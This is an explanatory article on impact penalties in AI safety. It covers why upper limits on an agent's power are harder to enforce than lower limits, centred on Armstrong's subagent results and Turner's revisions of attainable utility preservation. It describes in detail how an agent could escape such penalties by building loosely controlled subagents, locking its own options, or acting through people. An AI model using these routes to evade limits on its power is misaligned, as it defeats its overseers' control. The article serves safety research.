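# Why it is easier to keep an AI from becoming too weak than too strong

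## Lower and upper limits on what an AI can do

Some safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) govern what a system does, while others govern what it is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. A rule about an ability can set a lower limit, which requires the ability to stay at or above a stated level. For example, an office robot must keep the ability to return to its charger. A rule can also set an upper limit, which requires an ability to stay at or below a stated level. For example, the same robot must never gain the ability to open the safe.

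In the mathematics that researchers use for limits on what an AI can do, changing a sign turns a lower limit into an upper one. But the two may not be equally easy to enforce. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, found that for one family of rules, an agent that can build other agents stays bound by the lower limits and mostly escapes the upper ones. Researchers disagree about how broadly that finding applies. Their disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

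### Agents, policies and attainable value

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) explain the vocabulary with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent makes the decisions. Its environment is everything it cannot change at will, which usually includes even the robot's own motors. A state describes the situation at one moment, which in this example is only whether the battery is high or low. In each state the agent picks an action: it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to base and recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

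A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. The can-collecting robot has two actions when its battery is high and three when it is low, so it has six policies if it always acts the same way in the same state. One of them is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away is now worth 0.9³, or 0.729.

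Attainable value, written V, combines these pieces. It is the most of a given reward that an agent could collect from a state if it tried its best:

V(s) = max over all policies π of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here R is the reward and E stands for the expected (average) result of following the policy.

Suppose that the robot stands three steps from its charger, and that R is 1 the first time it docks and 0 otherwise. Walking straight there has a value of 0.9³, or 0.729. Taking a two-step detour has a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.590, and standing still has a value of 0. The attainable value, V, is the largest of these, 0.729. It measures how well the robot could do if docking were its only goal, even if the robot spends the whole day on cans.

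The safe works the same way. Say the key hangs on a hook five steps away, taking it uses one more step, and the safe is four steps beyond the hook. The robot could then open the safe in ten steps, and its attainable value for doing so is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. So it has some ability to open the safe before it has moved. Because abilities come in degrees in this framework, "never gain the ability to open the safe" in practice becomes the looser rule "never let the ability to open the safe rise above some reference level."

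Because V is a maximum, a lower limit is easier to check than an upper limit. Finding one policy that docks in three steps is enough to prove that V is at least 0.729. Proving that V is no higher requires showing that no other policy does better, which is easy for a robot with six policies and much harder for a system with many.

### What "power" means

Attainable value concerns one reward at a time. Power, in this literature, is an agent's attainable value across many possible rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the standard formal version:

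Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over rewards R of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

Their small worked example gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. A third agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, but must come straight back each time. With γ = 0.9, its power is about 0.588, because when the neighbouring state has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step.

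These numbers depend on which rewards go into the average. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if the only reward considered is one for sitting in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats this dependence as the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking and adopts a definition without a distribution over rewards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers a definition by inclusion, in which one position gives at least as much power as another if every prospect open from the second is also open from the first. This avoids the average, but it leaves many pairs of positions unranked and doesn't provide the number that a penalty needs.

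Researchers also disagree about what follows from the definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not show that artificial agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. That objection matters less here than it might seem to, because a designer can want to limit how much power an agent has without any view on how many agents would seek more.

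### The general form of an impact penalty

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward when the agent moves the world, or its own abilities, away from a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition. An agent under an absolute ban on irreversible change could never break eggs to make an omelette, even if people wanted one. With a penalty, the agent can break the eggs if the reward for the task is large enough, but it would not break a vase to save a little time.

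For penalties on abilities, the agent's reward at each step takes this form:

r − β × Σₖ wₖ f( Vₖ(s) − Vₖ(s′) )

The task reward is r, and β sets the weight of the penalty relative to it. The index k runs over the abilities the designer chose to track, each with its own attainable value Vₖ and weight wₖ. The agent's state is s, and the baseline state is s′. The difference Vₖ(s) − Vₖ(s′) is the agent's excess power with respect to k, which is positive when the agent is more able than at the baseline and negative when it is less able. The function f turns that difference into a penalty.

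Everything about lower and upper limits sits in the choice of f. Take the robot at the moment when it has just lifted the key off its hook. The safe is now four steps away, so the attainable value for opening it is 0.656, up by 0.307 from the level it would have had if the robot had stood still all along. The walk has also left the charger eight steps away, and the attainable value for docking is down by 0.299, to 0.430. With a weight of one half on each ability, the three choices of f give different bills:

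| What the penalty covers | f(x) | Charger (x = −0.299) | Safe (x = +0.307) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls only (lower limit) | max(0, −x) | 0.299 | 0 | 0.149 |
| Rises only (upper limit) | max(0, x) | 0 | 0.307 | 0.154 |
| Both | absolute value of x | 0.299 | 0.307 | 0.303 |

If the step also brought a task reward of 0.5 and β were 2, the robot's net reward would be about 0.20 and 0.19 under the two one-sided penalties and about −0.11 under the two-sided one. None of these penalties is a hard limit, and how closely each approximates one depends on β. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that β must be set carefully, because the agent does nothing if it is too high and may do harm if it is too low. Their cautious procedure is to start with a high β and lower it until the agent completes its task, which works only if some intermediate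 values make the agent both safe and useful.

Readers of the original papers can easily get the sign wrong, because Krakovna and colleagues write the difference as baseline minus current state. In their notation, max(0, x) penalises falls. The difference above puts the current state first, so max(0, x) penalises rises.

### Two baselines

The formula needs a baseline state, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The inaction baseline assumes the agent has done nothing since the start, while the stepwise inaction baseline assumes it took its earlier actions but not its last one.

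The inaction baseline gives the comparison in the table, where the ability of the robot with the key to open the safe has risen by 0.307. The stepwise baseline compares it with a robot that walked to the hook and then paused instead of taking the key. That robot is five steps from opening the safe, which gives it an ability of 0.590, so the rise is only 0.066. Each earlier step towards the key had its own small rise, and the six rises add up to the same 0.307. The inaction baseline penalises the robot for the whole difference at every step for as long as the difference lasts, while the stepwise baseline penalises it for each change only once.

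A penalty applied repeatedly for the same change gives the agent a reason to undo that change. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simple simulated world where a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its destruction and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a rescued vase is a lasting deviation from the inaction baseline. With a two-sided penalty and that baseline, the agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, none of them put it back. Naiff and Goel point out that undoing is not always bad, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries ought to close it again. For an upper limit, undoing may be exactly what the designer wants, since the agent would return the key to its hook.

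The stepwise baseline also has weaknesses. Comparing only the states immediately after acting and after doing nothing misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the penalty for that action is calculated, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual fix is to project both states forward through some further steps of inaction and compare the results. Designers also deliberately exempted inaction from any penalty, so an idle agent receives none, whatever the machines it has already started are doing.

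### Where the question arises

The contrast between lower and upper limits appears in three areas of AI safety, which are impact penalties, shutdown designs and capability caps. In impact penalties, the contrast lies in the choice of f. Shutdown designs aim for an agent that lets its operators switch it off but doesn't switch itself off unasked. Capability caps are upper limits that a developer or the law sets on what a model or AI system can do.

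Armstrong's theorem covers part of the first of these areas. It applies to indexical penalties, which depend on what this particular agent could do. The robot's attainable value for opening the safe, for example, is a maximum over the robot's own policies. If the robot builds a second robot whose behaviour it cannot change at will, the second robot is part of the environment in Sutton and Barto's sense. The second robot is a subagent, meaning any system that an agent builds or starts and that then acts in the world. It may become very capable without raising the first robot's attainable value. A penalty on events in the world, such as the safe being open, does not depend on who could have opened the safe, and under the inaction baseline, building a subagent does not avoid the penalty.

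The theorem might reflect something general about abilities, or just one way of writing a formula. People who take the asymmetry to be a mathematical fact start from the maximum in the definition of V and expect trouble wherever a rule tries to keep a maximum low. Others think that a better penalty can limit power. They start from attainable utility preservation, the two-sided penalty proposed in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), and regard the loophole as a fault in how current formulas measure power. A third view is that designers should penalise only losses, as relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, does in its original form. If that is right, the failure of upper limits matters little, and there is a case for leaving them out, because a penalty on every change can also stop an agent from making changes that people want.

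The choice between these views depends on four points. The first is shutdown, which is the hardest point for anyone who would penalise only losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off loses no abilities and so incurs no penalty. The second is whether a test can establish that an ability is absent, since a failed attempt shows only that one policy fell short. The third is whether removing an ability is effective, because a developer may train it out of a model, but this does little if somebody else can easily put it back. The fourth is whether other designs work better than a penalty on attainable value, for instance by restricting what happens to the safe instead of the robot's chances of opening it.

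## The view that the asymmetry is a mathematical fact

Armstrong's theorem shows that once an agent has built a subagent, a penalty on the agent for losing an ability also covers the two acting together, but a penalty for gaining one does not. The proof takes a few lines. Most of the disagreement between Armstrong and his critics was about how easily an agent could use a subagent to gain abilities without being penalized.

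### The power of the agent and the power of the pair

Consider one tracked reward, such as the reward for opening the safe. Let v(s, [π, ρ]) be the expected amount of that reward from state s if the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows policy ρ. The agent wrote the subagent's program, so the subagent's behaviour can depend on the agent's. If the agent follows π, the subagent follows σ(π), where σ stands for the program. The agent's excess power is

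P(agent) = max over π of v(s, [π, σ(π)]) − V(s′)

and the excess power of the pair is

P(pair) = max over π and ρ of v(s, [π, ρ]) − V(s′)

Both formulas subtract the same inaction baseline, V(s′). In the formula for the agent, only the agent chooses freely, and the subagent responds as its program dictates. In the formula for the pair, both do whatever would produce the most reward. Every combination of policies that counts towards the agent's maximum also counts towards the pair's, so the pair's can never be smaller:

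P(pair) ≥ P(agent)

A designer wants to penalise P(pair) but can usually calculate only P(agent), because calculating P(pair) requires a list of the subagents and everything each could do. Penalising P(agent) therefore serves the designer's purpose only if an agent that keeps P(agent) low also keeps P(pair) low.

### What each penalty guarantees

If the penalty applies only to falls in power, f(x) = max(0, −x), extra power never increases it. The pair has at least as much power as the agent, so its penalty is no higher. Suppose the baseline is 10 and the agent can now attain only 7, a measured shortfall of 3. The pair can attain at least 7, because the subagent could follow its program, so the pair's shortfall is at most 3.

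Under a penalty on rises, f(x) = max(0, x), extra power increases the penalty, and the same inequality is now a problem for the designer because the measured penalty can be too low. Suppose the baseline is 10, the agent can attain 10 and the pair could attain 50. The measured excess is 0, but the true excess is 40. The measured excess would still be 0 if the pair could attain 5,000.

Part of the upper limit survives. Whatever the agent and subagent actually do is one of the combinations that count towards the agent's maximum, so the reward they actually bring about obeys

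v(s, [actual π, σ(actual π)]) − V(s′) ≤ P(agent)

In the example, the pair will produce no more than 10 of the tracked reward, even though it could produce 50. The penalty was meant to limit the pair's ability, but it only limits the reward the pair actually produces. A two-sided penalty is the sum of the two one-sided penalties, so it keeps the pair from becoming too weak and keeps the actual reward from going too high, but it does not limit how much reward the pair could produce.

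The proof relies only on P(agent) being an underestimate of P(pair). If an underestimate is above a floor, the true figure is too, but if it is below a ceiling, the true figure may still exceed the ceiling. An overestimate would reverse the asymmetry. If a designer had a figure that was never lower than the pair's true power, keeping that figure under a ceiling would keep the pair under it as well, but keeping it above a floor would guarantee nothing about the pair. It is mathematically certain that an error in one direction undermines only one kind of limit, but the error goes in this direction because the designer measures one agent when two are at work.

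The theorem's two halves also differ in strength. The guarantee for lower limits holds in every world and for every subagent. For upper limits, the theorem shows only that no such guarantee exists, so Armstrong needed examples to show that an agent could escape them.

### The red and blue buttons

In the main example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the agent is a robot on a small grid that moves one square per turn, horizontally or vertically. It can also handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. Three parts lie to its west, and it can assemble them into a subagent with the same abilities. The agent's task is to get a robot onto a blue button in the east, which gives a reward of 1 the first time. The designer uses a red button to measure power, by tracking a separate reward that is 1 the first time any robot steps on it. The penalty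 applies to any increase in how much of that reward the agent could attain.

The agent starts eight squares from the red button. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.9, its attainable value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Nothing in this world changes while the agent is idle, so the inaction baseline stays at 0.43.

Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one runs past the red button, and on the square next to that button the agent's attainable value would be 0.90, 0.47 above the baseline. The long one keeps the agent at least eight squares from the red button until it has passed through a one-way door beside the blue button. If the penalty has a high weight, the agent takes the long corridor. It reaches the blue button after 28 turns, so the reward for pressing it is worth only 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05, at the start.

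A subagent can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in 9 turns. If building the subagent takes 10 turns, the reward is worth 0.9¹⁹, or 0.14, which is more than twice what it is worth without building one. Building is the better choice whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns and carries no penalty.

When the subagent is next to the red button, its own attainable value is 0.90, but the penalty depends on the agent's attainable value. The agent is still eight squares away, and the subagent will not press the button for it. The agent's best option is to walk there, which is worth 0.43, so the measured excess is 0.

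This only works if the agent gives up some control. If the subagent would obey an order to go south, the agent's best policy for pressing the red button would be to shout that order. The agent's attainable value would then be 0.90, as if it stood in the subagent's place, and the subagent would have to take the long corridor to avoid the penalty. The same problem arises during construction, because the agent could reprogram a half-built robot to go to the red button. Armstrong's solution is for the agent to write the program early, make it hard to change and attach the legs last. The program tells the subagent to do nothing until it is clear that the agent is not pursuing the red button, and then to start the task. The agent's attainable value is calculated for the hypothetical case in which it does pursue the red button. In that case the subagent would stay out of the way, so building it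 does not change the attainable value.

The subagent still has to respect the limit on actual outcomes. Armstrong shows this by moving the red button into the short corridor, where any robot passing through has to step on it. If the subagent went that way, the agent could collect the tracked reward by waiting, and its attainable value would rise from 0.48 (seven squares away) to 1 as the subagent approached. The subagent therefore takes the long way round, a route the agent itself would be penalised for taking.

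He then changes the tracked reward so that a robot receives it only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. Now the subagent can walk straight across, as long as it pauses for one extra turn. The agent cannot use that trick, because its attainable value depends on the policy that would collect the reward, and that policy would leave out the extra turn.

In some worlds, sending a subagent carries the smallest penalty of any option. If Armstrong removes the one-way door, even the long corridor ends within eight squares of the red button. The agent is then penalized on every route, but it can avoid any penalty by staying at the start and sending a subagent.

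Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020), a companion post on how a subagent could become powerful, describes a world where a robot can gain more power than it would by standing near a button. Alcoves along a corridor contain glowing squares, and once the robot reaches one, it can teleport anywhere. No path leads to the red button, so the robot can press it only if it can teleport. If pressing the button gives a reward of 1, the robot's attainable value is 0.9³, or 0.73, when it is two moves from a glowing square and 0.81 when it is one move away. With a heavy enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square.

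With the penalty in place, the agent never learns to teleport, but it can build a subagent without changing its own distance from a glowing square, and then do nothing. The subagent walks to the glowing square and teleports to the blue button. Armstrong calculates that this is worthwhile if walking to the blue button would take three turns longer than building the subagent. The agent incurs no penalty, even though the subagent can now go anywhere in this world.

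### When the agent has to hand over its legs

To test a lower limit, Armstrong moves the red button off the long corridor, fifteen turns from the start, and penalises decreases instead of increases. The baseline is now 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The agent is penalised whenever it is more than fifteen turns from the red button, which rules out the short corridor but not the long one.

The agent still meets this limit if it waits at the start while a subagent takes the short corridor, because the limit requires only that the agent be able to reach the red button in fifteen turns. A real test needs a subagent that reduces the agent's own ability, so Armstrong supposes that the spare parts include no legs. The agent can then build a mobile subagent only by giving it the agent's own legs.

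Without legs, the agent can no longer reach the red button. If the subagent is independent and does not go there within fifteen turns, the agent's attainable value is below the baseline and the agent is penalized. If the subagent does go there in time, the attainable value stays high enough while the subagent is on its way. But the red button gives a reward only once, so the attainable value then drops to 0, and the agent is penalized 0.21 on every later turn. Either way, the agent cannot cripple itself without being penalized.

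However, it can give its legs to a subagent that obeys it. As long as the subagent stays close enough to the red button, the agent could order it there, even if the agent only ever sends it to the blue button. The lower limit allows this because the ability the limit protects still exists.

An agent therefore needs a subagent it does not control to escape an upper limit, but one it does control to meet a lower limit after giving up its own legs. To satisfy a two-sided penalty, it needs a subagent it partly controls. Armstrong describes one for a world where the agent started eight turns from the red button. Only the subagent has legs, and it stays within eight squares of the button. It would go to the button if the agent ordered it to, but would always take exactly eight turns. The agent's attainable value is then exactly 0.43, even if the subagent could get there sooner.

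Naiff and Goel accept that subagents do not directly break a lower limit, but point out that the limit also protects less as power grows. A very powerful agent can change the world drastically and still be able to do everything it could do before. For example, a pair that could attain 50 where the baseline is 10 could lose 40 and still meet the baseline. The theorem guarantees that the abilities remain, but not that the agent leaves the world alone.

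### How the result depends on the baseline

All of these results assume the inaction baseline. Krakovna pointed out to Armstrong that the baseline matters as well as the measure, and Armstrong worked out the consequences in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020). In a world without chance events, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, whatever the penalty measures and whichever direction of change it covers.

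Once a subagent exists, the agent can therefore stay idle forever. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and in the button world the agent can avoid this by programming the subagent to do nothing for two turns and act freely afterwards. During those two turns, the agent's quickest way to the red button is still to walk, so its attainable value stays the same. After that, the subagent could even take away the agent's ability to reach the button, and the agent would incur no penalty as long as it stayed idle.

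Armstrong collected the results in *Subagents and impact measures* (2020), a set of summary tables:

| What the penalty covers | Does a subagent defeat it under the stepwise inaction baseline? | Does a subagent defeat it under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Yes | No |
| Falls in the agent's abilities | Yes | No |
| Rises in the agent's abilities | Yes | Mostly |

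The asymmetry appears only under the inaction baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, lower limits fail as completely as upper ones.

Armstrong thinks the results undermine attainable utility preservation, which was meant to limit power, more than relative reachability, which was meant to preserve options. A commenter suggested fixing attainable utility preservation by having it track the same rewards as relative reachability, one for reaching each possible state. The reply was that both measures have the same formal problem, and the results affect them differently only because one requires low power and the other requires high power. This is consistent with the proof, which depends on f, not on which rewards the designer tracks.

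Another commenter thought it unfair to judge the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the forward projections that designers add to catch delayed effects. With rollouts, the comparison includes what the subagent does later. The commenter proposed tracking a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent was created. In a world where nothing changes by itself, an idle agent would never collect this reward, but a subagent that did anything would, so the agent would incur a penalty for building one.

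Armstrong objected that this would require a general way to identify subagents, which he suspected was impossible. The commenter seems to have been right that it requires only a way to recognise the starting state. Armstrong's stronger reply was that the agent will be deterred only if the penalty for building a subagent is higher than the penalty for other ways of doing the task. A designer who wants any work from the agent will have set the penalty's weight low enough to permit some of those other ways. The commenter agreed that this comparison matters.

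Armstrong also found that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the agent creates the subagent, so the asymmetry returns. In the teleporter world, the subagent must not press the red button, but it is free to learn to teleport. The rollouts have to assume the same policy as the baseline. If they assume that the agent follows a policy other than idling, the agent can program the subagent to protect the agent's abilities only while the agent follows that policy. The agent then stays idle, and the subagent has no restrictions.

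### Restricting one's own options

Armstrong came to see subagents as the clearest case of a more general loophole. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. Suppose the agent in the button world can lock its steering so that it cannot turn while walking. It does this and then walks down the short corridor. It cannot turn towards the red button as it passes, so its attainable value does not rise. It reaches the blue button without a subagent or a penalty.

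The agent would never have turned towards the red button, but it uses the lock to give up that option because merely having it would incur a penalty. Without the lock, the penalty would have kept the agent out of the short corridor. People who limit their own choices usually do so because they expect to be tempted later, but this agent expects no temptation.

An agent that cannot turn really is less able to press the red button, so this could reasonably be called a success for the upper limit. But designers track particular abilities as signs of general power, and the agent can restrict exactly those abilities. Suppose an agent learned to teleport and made itself unable to teleport to the red button. Its measured power would not have risen, even though it could teleport anywhere else in the world.

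A designer could try calculating the penalty as though the agent had never restricted itself. That works if someone outside the agent can tell its self-imposed restrictions from ordinary facts about the world, but a steering lock is a physical object, just as a wall is. A mathematical model can either remove "turn south" from the agent's list of actions or keep it and specify that it has no effect in this state. Armstrong found that the agent has the same reason to lock its steering under both descriptions.

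Armstrong imagines an extreme case in which an agent is boxed inside its own subagent. The subagent would obey the agent's orders in certain circumstances, but those circumstances never arise and the agent never gives orders. The subagent has the agent's goals, but the penalty measures only what the boxed agent could do, so the subagent is in effect the original agent with fewer restrictions. The fault therefore lies in what the penalty measures, and Turner later proposed fixing it by changing which reward the penalty tracks.

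### How hard it is to escape when the penalty covers many rewards

The button world has a single tracked reward. A real design would track many, and each one adds two conditions that a subagent has to meet. In Armstrong's general recipe for a two-sided penalty, the subagent first disables the agent, so the agent can only stay idle or ask for an increase in one of the tracked rewards. The subagent must then keep each reward at or below its baseline while the agent is idle, and be able to raise it to the baseline if the agent asks. With 1,000 tracked rewards, that makes 2,000 conditions.

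The conditions about requests are easier to meet than they look, because each belongs to a separate hypothetical case. The attainable value for opening the safe is calculated as if the agent pursued only that goal, and the same goes for docking. The subagent needs a response ready for each request but never has to satisfy them all at once. Under the stepwise baseline, a single response can cover every reward. If the agent starts pursuing any of them on the turn after the subagent's creation, the subagent dismantles itself, and the world returns to how it would have been without it.

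The conditions about what the subagent actually does are harder to meet. It takes only one course of action, which must keep all 1,000 rewards at or below their baselines at once. The more of the world the rewards cover, the fewer courses of action can do this. Armstrong accepted that a rich enough set of rewards would work much like a penalty on changes in the world, but he expected such a set to stop the agent from doing anything useful. A commenter on the *Appendix* disagreed, citing the set of all rewards that are weighted sums of the pixels in the agent's camera image. That set is very large, but the commenter saw no reason to think it would work like a penalty on billions of separate facts about the world.

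Armstrong does not think the number of conditions makes escape unlikely. A capable agent has many more actions available than a robot on a grid, and the subagent is intelligent too, so it can satisfy several constraints at once, which a simple tool cannot do. The penalty also doesn't have to reach zero, because almost anything useful the agent does will incur some penalty, and a subagent only has to incur less than the alternatives. He even argued that a penalty could push an agent into building a subagent, because few ordinary actions could adjust so many quantities so precisely.

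These arguments make escape plausible but do not show how often it would happen. Armstrong himself wrote the subagents' programs, for small worlds he had designed. He inferred that a superintelligent agent would do the same elsewhere, since nobody had proved it could not. He considered the construction stage the part of his argument most open to criticism.

One commenter saw a possible circularity in the examples, since the subagent's behaviour depends on which action would be best for the agent if it were pursuing the tracked reward, and that in turn depends on how the subagent will behave. Armstrong replied that the subagent does not need to work this out, because the agent can program it to get out of the way if the agent starts moving. Walking to the red button is then the best policy for pressing it, and any other action is a sign that the agent is not trying to press it. Another commenter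 pointed out that the examples implicitly enlarge the agent's set of actions by letting it give orders and write programs of any complexity. Armstrong agreed that this was worth stating, but thought it followed from the agent's ability to handle the objects around it.

Flo, who summarised the argument for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that the subagent would be as free as Armstrong claimed, because having to balance out every change in the agent's abilities might seriously constrain it. Armstrong answered that the subagent has the same goal as the agent, including the penalty, but that the penalty still counts only the agent's power. The subagent can therefore keep the penalty low by strengthening or weakening the agent as necessary. Flo replied that weakening the agent would bring a large penalty unless the change was reversible. That seems right for a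 two-sided penalty under the inaction baseline, where the lower limit protects the agent's abilities, but it does not help a designer who penalises only increases in power.

### The difficulty of defining a subagent

Adding the subagent's abilities to the penalty is an obvious remedy, but the designer would have to define in advance what counts as a subagent and what it could have done. Armstrong compares a subagent whose program sends it straight past the red button with a boulder rolling along the same path. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south makes little sense. But the subagent will not turn south either, and it is hard to say why its program should count as a choice when the boulder's momentum does not.

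Armstrong had already warned in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) that a flawed definition would encourage the agent to build something just outside it. A definition that missed a few odd cases would be good enough for most purposes, but here the agent has a reason to look for those cases.

Later work on agency has not supplied a definition designers could use. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of partly arbitrary commitments that include where to draw the system's boundary. Nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and the choice among them affects the theorem. Armstrong's problem arises when an observer draws a separate boundary around each robot, but if one boundary encloses both, they count as a single agent whose power is P(pair), and the loophole disappears.

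Watching what a system does would not show whether it is an agent either. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), agency involves what a system could do under other conditions as well as what it is doing now. A thermostat adjusts its output to its surroundings, but few people would call it an agent. The paper offers a necessary condition for agency, which could rule out some objects but could not confirm that any of the rest were agents.

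Formal work can avoid the difficulty by assuming it is already solved. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies how to make an agent accept correction from its operators and pass that property on to any agents it creates. Its model includes a known set of actions that create agents without the property, so a penalty can refer to those actions directly. Designers have no such list for an agent that assembles machines out of spare parts.

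One commenter on Armstrong's post considered removing the baseline term from the penalty, a remedy that needs no definition. An idle agent would then be penalized for whatever it could attain, including anything a subagent made possible. But the agent would also have a reason to stop people around it from becoming good at the tracked goals, because the formula treats people and subagents alike. The commenter compared this with deciding whether parents are responsible for a vase their son broke, which depends on his age and many other things. Another commenter called responsibility a distraction and expected a simple measure to be enough.

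An agent can also act through people, which a definition limited to machines would miss. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent that cannot build a subagent might persuade a person to act for it. If that person then acts on their own judgement and no longer takes orders, the agent's attainable value need not rise, whatever the person does.

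## The view that a better penalty can hold power down

Alex Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation with two colleagues, agreed that a subagent could defeat it. Commenting on Armstrong's *Appendix*, he said the method fails because its measurement stops tracking the agent's real power, and he called this the main open problem in impact measurement. But he expected a solution, because he thought it should be possible to define an agent's own power cleanly.

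Turner argues that an agent gains power to achieve its own goals. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, builds factories because factories make paperclips. The penalty, however, measures power by a stand-in, such as the ability to reach a red button. A capable agent will look for plans that serve its goal and leave the stand-in unchanged, and building a subagent, as Armstrong described, is one such plan. Turner therefore proposed penalising the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal.

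Turner's "catastrophic convergence conjecture" also gave him a reason to think that limiting power would be enough. The conjecture is that goals that conflict with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If so, an agent with no reason to gain power would have no reason to cause a catastrophe, and the designer would not have to specify human values. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

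### The original formula

In the original version, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which exist only to measure what the agent could do. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most of reward i that the agent could collect from state s if it took action a now and did its best afterwards. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one turn. The agent's reward is then

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

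Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is two-sided and uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which means it compares each action with a pause. Dividing the penalty by the scale makes the result independent of the auxiliary rewards' units, since doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both.

In the office robot example, the robot is at the hook, the auxiliary rewards are for docking and opening the safe, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q for the safe is 0.590 if the robot takes the key and 0.531 if it pauses. Q for docking is 0.387 either way, so the penalty is 0.059. With a scale of 0.919 and λ at 0.67, taking the key reduces the robot's reward by about 0.04.

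Turner and colleagues used 0.67 as their default weight and drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random. Five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their small simulated worlds, although none described the side effects they wanted to prevent. They took this as evidence that abilities tend to increase and decrease together, so that protecting a few arbitrary ones protects many others.

### Four revisions

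In 2020 Turner reworked the formula for an agent intelligent enough to compute its attainable values exactly. He began with a single auxiliary reward for survival, which is 1 on every turn that the agent is switched on. Seizing resources or escaping shutdown would make survival easier, so it would normally raise the agent's measured power. But the agent could gain power for other purposes without raising this measure if it built a machine that monitors its behaviour and, if it ever starts pursuing survival for its own sake, limits it to its original chances of survival.

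The first revision replaces the auxiliary reward with R, the agent's own task reward. The agent cannot become more able to earn R while its measured ability to earn R stays the same.

This creates a new problem. Q includes the reward for the current action, so an agent that makes a paperclip would be penalized for the paperclip itself. Turner's second revision ignores immediate reward and compares only the reward the agent could get from the next turn onwards. The agent can now collect any amount of immediate reward without penalty, as long as its future prospects do not improve. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if collecting immediate reward is safe.

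The third revision changes how the penalty is scaled. The old penalty was divided by the agent's attainable value, so it shrank as the agent grew more powerful. Turner thought it should grow instead, because an agent might go from 50% to 90% of the best possible result by being useful and taking basic security precautions, but going from 90% to 99% probably means taking power away from people. Comparing an action with a single idle turn also misses slow threats. If the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes, pausing for one turn hardly affects its chances of stopping them, so the penalty for stopping them is close to zero. Turner therefore divided the penalty by how much the agent would lose by pausing for one turn. A small gain in power then counts in full if it is the most the agent could have gained.

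Finally, he penalised only increases. Many cautious plans leave the agent less able to earn R, for instance because they use up an opportunity that comes only once, and he saw no reason to discourage them. The result is

R(s, a) − λ × max(0, E[V after a] − E[V after ∅]) / ( V(s) − Q(s, ∅) )

where V and Q now refer to the task reward. If the denominator is zero because doing nothing is already the best option, the agent does nothing.

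The last revision replaces a two-sided penalty with one that sets only an upper limit, and Armstrong's theorem offers no guarantee for penalties of that kind. Turner was relying on the choice of reward to make up for the missing guarantee.

### Why a subagent should bring no benefit

Turner's case rests on a short inequality. The agent maximises the penalised reward, not R itself, so it might seem able to raise the first while keeping the second down. But the penalty is never negative, so every policy earns at most as much penalised reward as plain reward. The best penalised total therefore cannot exceed the best plain total:

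V(penalised reward) ≤ V(R)

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 and incurs penalties of 4, while another earns 8 and incurs penalties of 1. The highest attainable value is 10 for the plain reward and 7 for the penalised reward. A designer who keeps the plain value low therefore also caps the penalised value. Turner acknowledged that the penalised value could still rise until it reached the plain one, but he did not think this was a serious problem.

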